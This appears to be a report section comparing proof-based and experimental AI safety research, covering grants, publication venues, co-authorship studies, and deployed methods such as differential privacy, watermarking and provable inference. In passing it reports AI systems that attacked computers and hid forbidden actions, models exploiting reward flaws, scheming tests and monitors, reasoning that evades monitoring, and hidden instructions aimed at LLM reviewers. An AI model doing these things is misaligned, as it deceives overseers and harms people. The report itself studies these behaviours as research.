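11. Experiments on monitoring AI systems and attacking their safeguards

The areas are not listed in order of importance. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". It also said that many of the questions concerned debate and other forms of scalable oversight because its own teams and their collaborators had concentrated on those topics.

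UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the section for complexity theorists, asks for guarantees and impossibility results about scalable oversight. It says high confidence in alignment will require formal guarantees as well as empirical observations. UK AISI hopes that a good definition will make hard questions approachable, as the definition of entropy did for information theory.

Two of the fund's seven advisers endorsed it because it seeks provable guarantees. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs, considers guarantees essential because AI is an attractive target for attackers. The computer scientist Andrea Lincoln told UK AISI that guarantees are suitable wherever a solution must withstand optimization pressure. Training puts a model under such pressure because it rewards whatever raises the model's score, including fooling the judge. The other advisers include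 Zico Kolter, who developed one of the first certified defences, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for experiments on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed a week for the first assessment and four weeks for shortlisted applicants to develop their plans with a research sponsor. The press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* says the 60 projects are in eight countries. The average grant is £450,000 if the whole £27 million goes to these projects.

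UK AISI judged applicants on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the practical use of the results and the strength of the team, and did not require one particular kind of evidence. It names mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the funded fields, but its announcement doesn't show how many awards or how much money went to each.

The announcements describe six awards in enough detail to classify by main product:

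- **Mathematical models.** The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including when a system should forget what it has learned about a user. Ben Van Roy, in Stanford's department of management science and engineering, is developing a general model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system.
- **Systems and experiments.** LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language, so the checker's approval is not a mathematical proof. A group in Tübingen is studying whether models can tell when they are being tested. That grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years, according to *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026).
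- **Mixed or unclear.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and will test it at a meaningful scale. John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, will study what data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* doesn't say whether theorems or experiments will answer the question.

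Six awards are too few to show how the fund's 60 awards were divided among fields, especially as UK AISI chose three of the six to illustrate the fund's range. They do show that operations researchers and economists received funding, as well as machine-learning groups.

Training shows why a project may need both mathematics and experiments. An ordinary training run resembles a ball rolling over hilly ground and losing energy until it settles in a dip. It is hard to predict which dip. In Silverstein and Ganguli's method the ball keeps its energy, and a formula gives the probability of finding it in each region. The formula is a mathematical result, but only experiments can show whether it remains useful for a large model and whether the regions correspond to safer behaviour.

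The British government expected a second round to open in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though UK AISI expected to offer other academic grants. UK AISI's list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, had announced no second round by late October.

### Grants to research groups

Aaronson's group at the University of Texas at Austin has $1.65 million over three years from Open Philanthropy for research on AI safety and complexity theory, according to Good Ventures. That averages $550,000 a year, about the cost of a small academic group.

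Open Philanthropy has made larger sums available for experimental work. In April 2022 it recommended $16.6 million for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems (Good Ventures, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*). Ganguli received some of this money for interpretability work, and four years later received money from the Alignment Project for a more mathematical idea. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million in a call for technical safety research. Most of the call's 21 research areas were experimental, but it also invited theoretical work on what training tends to produce and methods for estimating rare failures from a model's weights, which the Alignment Research Center studies.

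Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, and its grants have grown. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive calling this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that the base grant is $108 million and that the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. Resolution plans to pass a small part of the grant on to other researchers.

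It describes its work as "rigorous alignment research" that will either bring "higher-confidence alignment" closer or show why alignment is hard. This could include theorems, but better experiments can also raise confidence, so the grant can't be counted as funding for provable guarantees.

Another nonprofit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), more explicitly seeks precise definitions of safety, mechanisms with guarantees, and proofs of what is impossible. Its founders come from cryptography and other fields. RESI shares Dijkstra's view that testing can reveal bugs but cannot prove their absence. It nevertheless presents its work as a complement to evaluation and interpretability.

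Coefficient Giving also gave Redwood Research a grant of $36 million (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). This mainly experimental organization therefore received about as much as all 60 projects of the Alignment Project together, which received £27 million, or about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution to the Alignment Project.

### What the sums leave out

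The table lists programmes and grants by year. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Programme or grant | Years | Sum | Awards | Evidence or work required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | from 2017 | — | — | Verification at the design stage and monitoring during use |
| GARD | from 2019 | — | — | Theory, and defences tested against attacks |
| Alignment of deep learning systems | 2022 | $16.6m | — | Work with deep learning systems |
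| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023–24 | $20m planned; $10.9m in first round | 11 in first round | Analysis backed by experiment, proof or both, with validation in every project |
| AIQ | from 2024 | — | — | Mathematical guarantees combined with measurement |
| Safeguarded AI | 2024–27 | £59m | — | At first, guarantees for AI outputs; now machine-checked proofs about software, with attacks by a separate team |
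| Open Philanthropy's technical safety call | 2025 | about $40m planned | — | Mostly experiments, with some theory |
| Alignment Project | 2025–26 | £27m | 60 | Any kind suited to the question |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | $36m | 1 | Mainly experimental organization |
| Resolution | 2026 | $160m, of which $52m is conditional | 1 | "Rigorous alignment research" |
| Aaronson's group | three years | $1.65m | 1 | Research on AI safety and complexity theory |

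Adding up the rows for each method would give a misleading total, because Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and the Alignment Project both funded proofs and experiments, and neither published how much went to each. Even a single project's spending may be hard to divide. If a team spends three years on a proof and six months testing it on a robot, the robot may still account for most of the cost.

The same sum can also pay for more theoretical work than experimental work, because a complexity theorist needs little beyond a salary, while an experimenter may need thousands of hours on expensive processors. A theoretical field that gets a tenth of the money could therefore have much more than a tenth of the researchers. The Alignment Project offered computing credits in addition to its grants, which makes the cash figures even harder to compare.

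The funders' totals overlap. NSF's total already includes $5 million from Open Philanthropy, and ARIA, which runs Safeguarded AI, also backs the Alignment Project. NSF accepted only American institutions, and its first round went to universities, whereas the British fund also paid nonprofits and researchers abroad. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes its teams as experts in formal verification, in category theory (the mathematics of how structures fit together) and in fitting technology to the people who use it.

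The largest gap in this comparison is company spending. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company invests heavily in safety but gives no total. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund. In 2023 it had promised a new alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, but it dissolved the team in 2024. Outsiders can't convert that share of computing power into a research budget.

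Companies disclose some of the outside work they fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients through its AI Safety Fund. The calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect when AI agents scheme against their users, based only on the agents' visible behaviour.

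OpenAI suggests that companies have the advantage in research that needs their strongest models and a lot of computing power, while independent groups can pursue theory that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. This is a sensible reason for a company to fund outside theorists. A count of public grants will overstate theory's share of the whole field, because most experimental work happens inside companies and isn't counted.

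## Publication venues, co-authorship and citations

AI companies keep most of their safety budgets private, but like universities and nonprofits, they publish papers. Publication records show who worked together, which venues accepted the work and who cited it later. Existing counts sort papers by topic or community rather than by method, so they give only indirect evidence of how proofs and experiments compare.

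### Where proofs and experiments appear

Specialists in formal verification meet at the Computer Aided Verification (CAV) conference, where Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex in 2017. In addition to the usual peer review, a separate committee can run a paper's software to check whether it reproduces the reported results. Theoretical computer scientists send much of their best work to the conferences STOC and FOCS, where reviewers expect a complete proof and seldom ask for an experiment. The proof that someone can plant a backdoor no efficient test will find appeared at FOCS in 2022. Operations researchers rely more on journals, which are slower. Aghaei and colleagues released their decision tree method as a preprint in 2021, and the journal *Operations Research* published it in 2025.

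Many researchers who work on guarantees publish at machine-learning conferences instead, alongside experimenters. Three pairs of papers illustrate this, each with one mainly about proofs and one mainly about experiments. On robustness, Wong and Kolter trained networks with certificates, and Mądry and colleagues trained them against attacks. On debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved theorems about doubly-efficient debate, and Khan and colleagues ran experiments with judges. On interpretability, Gross and colleagues used explanations to shorten proofs, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used patching to automate the search for circuits in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

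| Paper | Main product | First posted online | Conference | Approximate wait | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | Certificates | November 2017 | ICML, July 2018 | 8 months | 2 |
| Mądry and colleagues | Experiments | June 2017 | ICLR, spring 2018 | 10 months | 5 |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Theorems | November 2023 | ICML, July 2024 | 8 months | 3 |
| Khan and colleagues | Experiments | February 2024 | ICML, July 2024 | 5 months | 10 |
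| Gross and colleagues | Proofs | June 2024 | NeurIPS, December 2024 | 6 months | 8 |
| Conmy and colleagues | Experiments | April 2023 | NeurIPS, December 2023 | 7 months | 5 |

At these conferences, papers with proofs took no longer to publish than experimental papers, so journal delays come from the venue rather than the mathematics. Six hand-picked papers can't show how long authors usually wait, however. Machine-learning reviewers usually like to see a method work on a trained model. Two of the three guarantee papers showed this, while the debate paper was accepted with theorems alone.

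Authors who work between fields often have to reach several audiences. Wong and Kolter listed their paper on the preprint server arXiv under optimization as well as machine learning, and Gross and colleagues listed theirs under logic. Gross and colleagues posted 14 versions between June and December 2024. They presented the work at an ICML workshop, described it on the Alignment Forum (a website for alignment researchers), and then published it at NeurIPS. A talk in the monthly online Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars also covered it.

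### Review at conferences, on forums and inside companies

Many AI safety researchers think peer review takes too long. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Adam Gleave, founder of the nonprofit FAR.AI, said people have usually seen the big papers on social media before the conference meets.

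Some researchers publish first, or only, on the Alignment Forum or its parent site LessWrong. Readers there often respond quickly and in detail, but nobody assigns a sceptical reviewer. Even people who work on alignment professionally must earn the trust of existing members before they can become members of the Alignment Forum.

The AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't submit to machine-learning conferences. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write conference papers, and that they were too busy. The first reason is the most worrying for reliability, because colleagues tend to share assumptions. Specialists in language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability rediscover existing methods because they have little contact with mainstream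 venues.

In debate research, Barnes first described the obfuscated arguments problem in a forum post. Theorists from outside the original team later corrected the theorem that addressed the problem.

Conference reviewers are unpaid, and some overworked academics now hand the job to ChatGPT. ICML has condemned the practice and has banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a language model. Unlike experimenters, theorists can partly compensate for poor reviewing by running their arguments through a proof checker, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues did with one of theirs.

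Companies also review papers internally. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. Such reviewers have much more to object to in an experiment that shows a product behaving badly than in a theorem about an idealized debater. If other companies do the same, some empirical work is missing from the public record, particularly unfavorable findings.

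### A pilot study of worst-case evidence

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University has tried to measure the standard of evidence in alignment papers. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that average performance is the wrong target for safety claims, because a system with an excellent average can still have rare, severe failures. Navaie read ten papers and recorded whether each had certain features, such as results for worst-case or adversarial conditions.

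Four of the ten, or 40%, reported such results (95% confidence interval 17% to 69%). All four were about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or robustness, where attacks are the subject. None of the six papers on learning from human feedback or mechanistic interpretability reported any. The 40% therefore depends on how many papers Navaie took from each area. With equal numbers from all four areas, the same pattern would have given 50%. The difference between areas is more interesting than the overall figure, but the sample included only one robustness paper and two interpretability papers.

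None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. Navaie considers this the strongest finding, since the upper end of the confidence interval is 28%. But a new paper can hardly cite a replication of its own result, because replications come after publication. Athalye and colleagues' attacks on nine defences were the kind of independent check Navaie wants, yet they would not have counted in favour of any of the nine.

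Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations. Navaie plans a larger study of at least 30 papers with a second reader, which will show whether the pattern holds. The worst-case reporting category would still count both proved bounds and failed attacks, so it would not measure how common guarantees are.

### Workshops where theorists and experimenters meet

In April 2025 the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at Berkeley held a five-day workshop with IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium. IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* lists 23 talks. On the first afternoon Ethan Perez of Anthropic, a co-author of Khan and colleagues' experiments, spoke about monitoring untrusted AI systems. Georgios Piliouras, a co-author of the theorems on doubly-efficient debate, spoke next. Later in the week Shafi Goldwasser asked what the theory of cryptography can contribute to AI safety, and Dan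 Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety talked about measuring capabilities and hazards.

Despite the workshop's name, only two talks, Geoffrey Irving's on scalable oversight and one by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, had "guarantees" in their titles. Raghunathan and Steinhardt, who had proved some of the first certificates for neural networks, spoke instead about how models behave on data unlike their training data and how AI can help people understand AI. Both kinds of researchers spoke at the workshop, but that doesn't show that they changed each other's work.

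Theoretical computer scientists held a workshop on trustworthy and interpretable AI at STOC in Salt Lake City in June 2026. In *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI*, the organizers concede that recent progress in generative AI "has largely proceeded without engaging with the theoretical foundations" their field developed. They argue that cryptography, learning theory, statistics and social choice theory (the study of how to combine people's preferences) already provide practical tools, such as methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data and for checking whether an AI system generated a text. The organizers addressed their invitation mainly to theorists, whom they wanted to persuade that AI is a good subject for them.

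ILIAD, a conference in Berkeley on the mathematics of alignment, started outside the usual academic conference system. More than 100 researchers were expected at the first one in August 2024. *Announcing ILIAD* listed topics including agent foundations and singular learning theory, a mathematical account of which solutions training tends to find. The conference moved closer to academic practice in 2025. That year's event, called ODYSSEY, had its own proceedings, open to submissions from the public, according to a copy of the conference site kept by Longterm Wiki.

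The organizers planned the third conference, in August 2026, for 150 to 200 people and let participants propose and lead sessions. Their invitation, *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID*, adds debate and scalable oversight to the topics named in 2024. Complexity theorists and logicians in MIRI's tradition now have a meeting in common, though it mainly brings theorists together with other theorists.

Experimenters have also asked for more contact with theorists. At a March 2026 workshop, described in FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals remain disconnected from empirical work, and discussed how theorists could make them more useful. Gleave proposed following civil and nuclear engineering by relying on modular design, rules of thumb that have held up in experiments, and tests of the whole system. Such engineering uses mathematics,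 but Gleave's examples, such as layered defences and deception detectors, are largely empirical.

General AI conferences now also cover the subject. The 2026 proceedings of AAAI, one of the oldest such conferences, include a special track on AI alignment.

### What counts of papers can show

The best-known map of the field is *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner and Acharya started from a database that groups papers by how densely they cite one another. They used keywords to find 42 groups that might concern safety, read titles to reduce these to 13, and then sampled abstracts, which left eight groups containing 15,197 papers.

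The largest group contained 4,406 papers, almost all about creating adversarial examples or defending against them. Another group, on testing and verifying machine-learning systems, had 781. The researchers estimated that 96% of the first group and 79% of the second were relevant to safety, each with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is roughly 4,230 relevant papers in the first group and 620 in the second, a ratio of nearly seven to one.

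The ratio does not compare experiments with proofs. The larger group may well include papers on certified defences, because they cite the attacks they defend against, and the smaller group includes testing as well as verification. Citations determined the groups, so researchers who test AI systems and researchers who verify them evidently cite each other enough to be grouped together. For people who check whole systems, the subject seems to matter more than whether they use testing or verification.

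Broader counts have the same problem. *The state of global AI safety research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, estimates that researchers released about 30,000 safety-related articles between 2017 and 2022, around 2% of all AI research. The average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. But the definition of safety is wide, and prominent topics include data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning. We can therefore learn little from the citation average about verification, or about the much smaller community that works on controlling advanced AI.

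A narrower definition can leave out work on verification. Two volunteers compiled a bibliography of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change society. They aimed to cover what safety organizations had produced from 2016 to 2020, and listed about 360 items in that core category. One of Raghunathan's co-authors complained that the list included their own work on certificates but left out Wong and Kolter's convex bounds and the 2019 paper on randomized smoothing. The list also included many DeepMind papers on almost identical topics, some of them sequels to Wong and Kolter's. The co-author suspected that the compilers were judging the motives behind a paper by the reputation of the organization that produced it.

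One compiler added the missing papers but expected to drop them later, along with most of DeepMind's, because they were aimed at nearer-term problems. The critic replied that if a few researchers at MIRI had worked on verification and nobody in universities had taken it up, their papers would probably have qualified. Wong and Kolter's work seemed to do worse on the same test, the critic argued, even though it had got many academics working on the problem. The compiler said that such MIRI papers should not have qualified either, and admitted that they lacked the expertise to tell which technical papers were important.

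The critic was right that motive is a poor guide to whether a theorem is useful. But a list including all work on robustness would have had thousands of papers, which was a practical problem for the compilers. Anyone who counts research on guarantees has to decide whether certificates for image classifiers belong in AI safety, and that decision can change the total severalfold.

### Who writes papers with whom

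The largest study of co-authorship concerns a different division, between AI safety and AI ethics, where ethics means work on fairness, accountability and present harms. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set.

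They found that 83.1% of links stayed within one field. Among links involving safety researchers, the figure was 73.5%, and among those involving ethics researchers, it was 68.2%. These figures are consistent with about 47 of every 100 links joining two safety researchers, 36 joining two ethics researchers and 17 joining one of each. The overall figure is the highest because a link between the fields counts once in the total but lowers both fields' shares. If authors chose collaborators without regard to field, about half the links would stay within a field.

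5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the overall separation figure from 83.1% to 90.7%. But 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields, so the fields are less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests.

None of this measures the distance between proof and experiment, because a certificate and a red-teaming experiment could both count as pure safety. The twelve conferences include none devoted to verification, operations research or theoretical computer science. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, partly because they are unreviewed and partly to avoid counting the same paper twice, so their data exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the original debate paper. Their method would suit the question with different keywords and the missing venues added.

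For *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), two social science PhD students at Columbia University took a smaller, more selective sample of 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. They picked papers that practitioners seem to regard as the canon and checked their choice against four reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single network, in which a chain of co-authors links any two people.

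Fewer than 10% of the authors across these papers had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often lay on the shortest co-authorship paths between others. Most authors with multiple affiliations had changed sector mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but universities were more central to the network because the companies' researchers wrote more with one another. The students compare the field to a trading zone, where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent.

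Their measure favours large teams, however. It gives each pair of co-authors on a paper with *n* authors a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1), which is meant to stop long author lists from dominating. Khan and colleagues' experimental paper has ten authors, who form 45 pairs weighted 1/3 each, or 15 in total. The doubly-efficient debate paper has three authors, who form three pairs weighted 0.71 each, or 2.1 in total. The experimental paper therefore contributes seven times as much to the network. Theorists usually write in small groups, so they will look more marginal than they are.

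Readers raised other problems with the sample. One pointed out that MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, had alone contributed to about 185 papers. The students replied that people in such programmes may list their university as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are.

Individual careers show more directly that some people work on both proofs and experiments, though these examples don't show how many do. Jonah Brown-Cohen, the first author of both papers of debate theorems, also co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on experiments with weak judges, as did Shah. Thomas Kwa and Lawrence Chan, who helped write the compact proofs paper, have also worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do.

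Co-authorship data also miss other ways a research community forms its views. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the community that grew out of concern about existential risk and effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good). They describe how it developed and spread its ideas through online community-building (including career advice and forums), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Of these, only the research papers would appear in a publication database.

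An abstract for a talk by Shazeda Ahmed at CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, describes this culture as one that fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge. On this view, anyone assessing the claims needs to understand the culture. Proofs are a partial exception, because a reader who rejects the community's priorities can still check a theorem. Those priorities still influence which theorems people try to prove and which assumptions they find natural.

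### Citations for the three pairs

The pairs of papers in the table can't be ranked by citations because counts for all six papers aren't available from one database on one date. The website Paper Digest placed Mądry and colleagues second among the most influential papers of ICLR 2018 in its March 2026 edition, but gave no citation count. An undated page on the MATS website lists 14 citations for Gross and colleagues. Combining such figures would be misleading because databases differ in which preprints and theses they include, and counts keep rising.

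Even matching counts would need adjusting for each paper's age and the size of its field. The paper by Conmy and colleagues came out 14 months before the one by Gross and colleagues. Field size can matter more than age. If one in ten papers in each of CSET's two groups cited that group's leading work, the adversarial-examples paper would have about 440 citations and the verification paper 78, though both would be equally well known among their own readers. The debate pair is the fairest comparison of the three because its papers came out less than three months apart and at the same conference.

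A citation also doesn't show why someone cited the paper. People who propose a new defence often test it with Mądry and colleagues' attack, and cite them for the tool whether or not they accept the conjecture about attackers. Athalye and colleagues cited the seven defences they broke, so each of those papers gained a citation because its defence had failed. Both teams who mapped co-authorship chose it over citations partly for this reason. The compilers of the bibliography saw another problem with citation totals, which include citations from papers unrelated to safety.

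Citations also don't show whether a result is correct or useful. Hundreds of people can cite a paper for its general idea without noticing an error in its proof. A sound certificate for a network in one aircraft may interest only the engineers who need it. Researchers can also influence later work by bringing what they know to new projects, which citations may not record. Gross and Agrawal, for example, later worked on Anthropic's project to verify software libraries.

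## What AI companies have adopted

Changes in how companies train, test or release their models are stronger evidence of influence than citations. By that standard, one experimental result has had far more influence than any theorem. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They trained a program to predict the answers and used its predictions as the robot's reward. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, although nobody had written a formula for a backflip. OpenAI later used the same method on the language model behind ChatGPT, and its competitors followed. Companies have also adopted methods with provable guarantees, but for narrower purposes, such as limiting what a model reveals about its training data.

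### When experiments on today's models apply to later ones

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the standard case for experimental research. Anthropic argues that researchers make fast progress only in close contact with what they study. It also expects some of the most serious problems to appear only in models close to human ability, and concludes that safety researchers need access to the most capable models available. The argument may be right, though it also suits a company that wanted to build such models anyway.

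It remains unclear how much a test of one model reveals about the next. Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped prove some of the first certificates for neural networks, took up this question in a series of essays. *More is different for AI* (Steinhardt, 2022) contrasts an Engineering approach, which extrapolates from experiments, with a Philosophy approach, which relies on thought experiments about very advanced systems. Steinhardt concludes that neither approach is satisfactory, that most machine-learning researchers underrate Philosophy, and that Philosophy gives too little weight to data.

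The main reason is that models sometimes change abruptly as they grow. Steinhardt's *Future ML Systems Will be Qualitatively Different* cites a study in which training models to follow instructions made small ones worse at new tasks and large ones better. Anyone who had tried the method only on small models would have dropped it. In another study, models above a certain size suddenly began to exploit flaws in their reward.

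A reader objected that all of this evidence came from experiments, and asked whether philosophers had ever predicted such changes better. The reply didn't claim that they had. It described machine learning as usually 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and recommended a mix closer to half and half. The objection is good, since the failure of extrapolation doesn't show that thought experiments succeed. The examples do support the more modest rule of testing a method at several sizes before relying on it at a larger one.

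Some experimenters have since reached a similar view of their own work. Apollo Research became known for testing whether models scheme against their users. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it lowered these tests to its second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Its first priority is now to find out how training produces scheming.

### The evidence in a system card

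When a company releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities and risks. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This matters because companies look for misbehaviour partly by reading what a model writes while it works.

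The finding is a test result, which could support a statistical bound if the testers had drawn the problems at random from a known source. If a model solved 30 of 100 such problems with no written reasoning, its true success rate on problems from that source would be between about 22% and 40%, with 95% confidence. The bound would not cover other kinds of problem, including those a model might meet while acting covertly.

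Proving that a model never secretly reasons about forbidden actions would require a definition of which internal computations count as reasoning, and nobody has one. A test can at least give a warning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

System cards also can't cover what happens after release. Lindsey mentions AI systems that attacked real people's computers and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's interpretability researchers now help investigate such incidents by looking for what the model was "thinking" when it acted. This is closer to forensic work than to a proof or a planned experiment, because investigators start from a single event and look for its cause.

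### Privacy with a stated limit

Language models can memorize passages from their training data and repeat them to strangers. Differential privacy limits this risk with a theorem about the training procedure. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let *S* be any set of possible trained models. A randomized training procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such choice,

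P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*) + *δ*.

If *ε* and *δ* are small, training with or without the record gives nearly the same range of results, so nobody who examines the model can learn much about whether the record was included.

Google released such a model, VaultGemma, in 2025. It has a billion parameters, and its guarantee has *ε* ≤ 2 and *δ* ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since *e*² is about 7.4, a pattern with a 1% chance of appearing in a model trained without a given sequence has at most about a 7.4% chance of appearing in one trained with it. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the sequence was in the training data can become at most about 88% sure.

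Google's researchers got the guarantee by limiting how far any one sequence could move the model's weights at each training step, then adding random noise to the combined change. The noise hides the influence of a single sequence but also slows learning. Google judged the resulting model about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

Google also tested VaultGemma by giving it the first 50 tokens of passages from the training data, and found no sign that the model could complete them from memory. The theorem covers every attack, not just this one, but it protects individual sequences rather than people or facts. If a phone number appears in two sequences, the factor of 7.4 becomes about 55, and if it appears in hundreds, the guarantee gives it practically no protection.

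### A watermark in use

OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's watermark, but Google uses a related one, SynthID, on text from Gemini. Google DeepMind described the method in the journal *Nature* in 2024. In the simplest version, the program draws two candidates for the next token according to the model's probabilities. It uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate a 0 or a 1, then picks the candidate with the higher number, choosing at random if they tie.

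To someone without the key, the two draws are equally likely to win, so the watermark doesn't change how often the model picks each token. It does make the winning token more likely to have a 1. Suppose the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens. Half the time both draws are the same token, which has a 1 with probability one half. Otherwise the winner has a 1 unless both tokens were assigned a 0, so the probability is three quarters. The average is 62.5%, compared with 50% in text that a person wrote. Over 200 such tokens, the difference is about three and a half times what chance would typically produce.

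Google strengthens the watermark's signal by holding a knockout tournament with up to 30 rounds, each with its own set of zeros and ones. A 30-round tournament would need about a billion candidates, so the program calculates the winner's probabilities directly instead of drawing the candidates. In almost 20 million Gemini responses, Google found no meaningful difference in how users rated watermarked and ordinary answers.

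The experiment was needed because the theorem covers probabilities averaged over keys, while users see finished answers from a working product. Neither the theorem nor the experiment shows that the watermark is hard to remove. Like Aaronson's watermark, it weakens when someone rewords the text, and it adds no signal when the model assigns all the probability to one next token.

### Error bars for evaluations

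Statistical theory has also influenced how companies compare models, though its guarantees are modest. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 independent questions correctly, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. In 2024 Evan Miller of Anthropic urged researchers to report such margins and showed how the simple formula for calculating them can give misleading results.

Many tests include several questions about the same passage. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions on 100 passages, ten for each, and a model always gets all ten questions on a passage right or all ten wrong. The test then provides only as much evidence as 100 questions, and the margin of error rises from 2.5 to about 7.8 points. This is an extreme case, but Miller found that accounting for these groups could more than triple the margin on popular tests. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing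 software, can now make this correction.

Researchers can also gain precision by comparing two models question by question. Suppose one gets 80% right and the other 82%. If they answered different sets of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.4 points, so the 2-point gap could easily be chance. If they answered the same 1,000 questions and their results differed on only 60, with the higher-scoring model right on 40 of those and the other right on 20, the margin falls to about 1.5 points. The gap is then fairly good evidence that one model is better at this kind of question, though not that the questions measure anything important.

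### Proving which model answered

A user who has read a system card still can't check that the model answering is the one the company tested. A routing service might substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might alter the text on its way to the user. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for ruling out both. The company first commits to a model, which it can do by publishing a short code that fits only that model's weights. It then attaches to each response a proof that the committed model produced it. Anthropic developed the system with cryptographers from several institutions, including MIT and EPFL in Lausanne.

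If outside testers evaluated the committed model, such proofs would let users check that their answers came from the model that was tested. Anthropic also suggests that governments or companies could use the proofs to check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

FlashProve is an open-source prototype, and the computation it requires is a major obstacle to its use. Proving a response takes 70 to 95 times as much work as generating it, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). (MoE, or mixture of experts, is a design in which only some parts of the model work on each token.) At that rate, a response that takes one second of computing to generate takes more than a minute to prove. A company might accept this for occasional audits, but hardly for every conversation. AI-written proofs about software, such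 as Anthropic's for 123 open-source libraries, are closer to practical use because a program needs a new proof only when it changes.

### What AI agents fixed in small models

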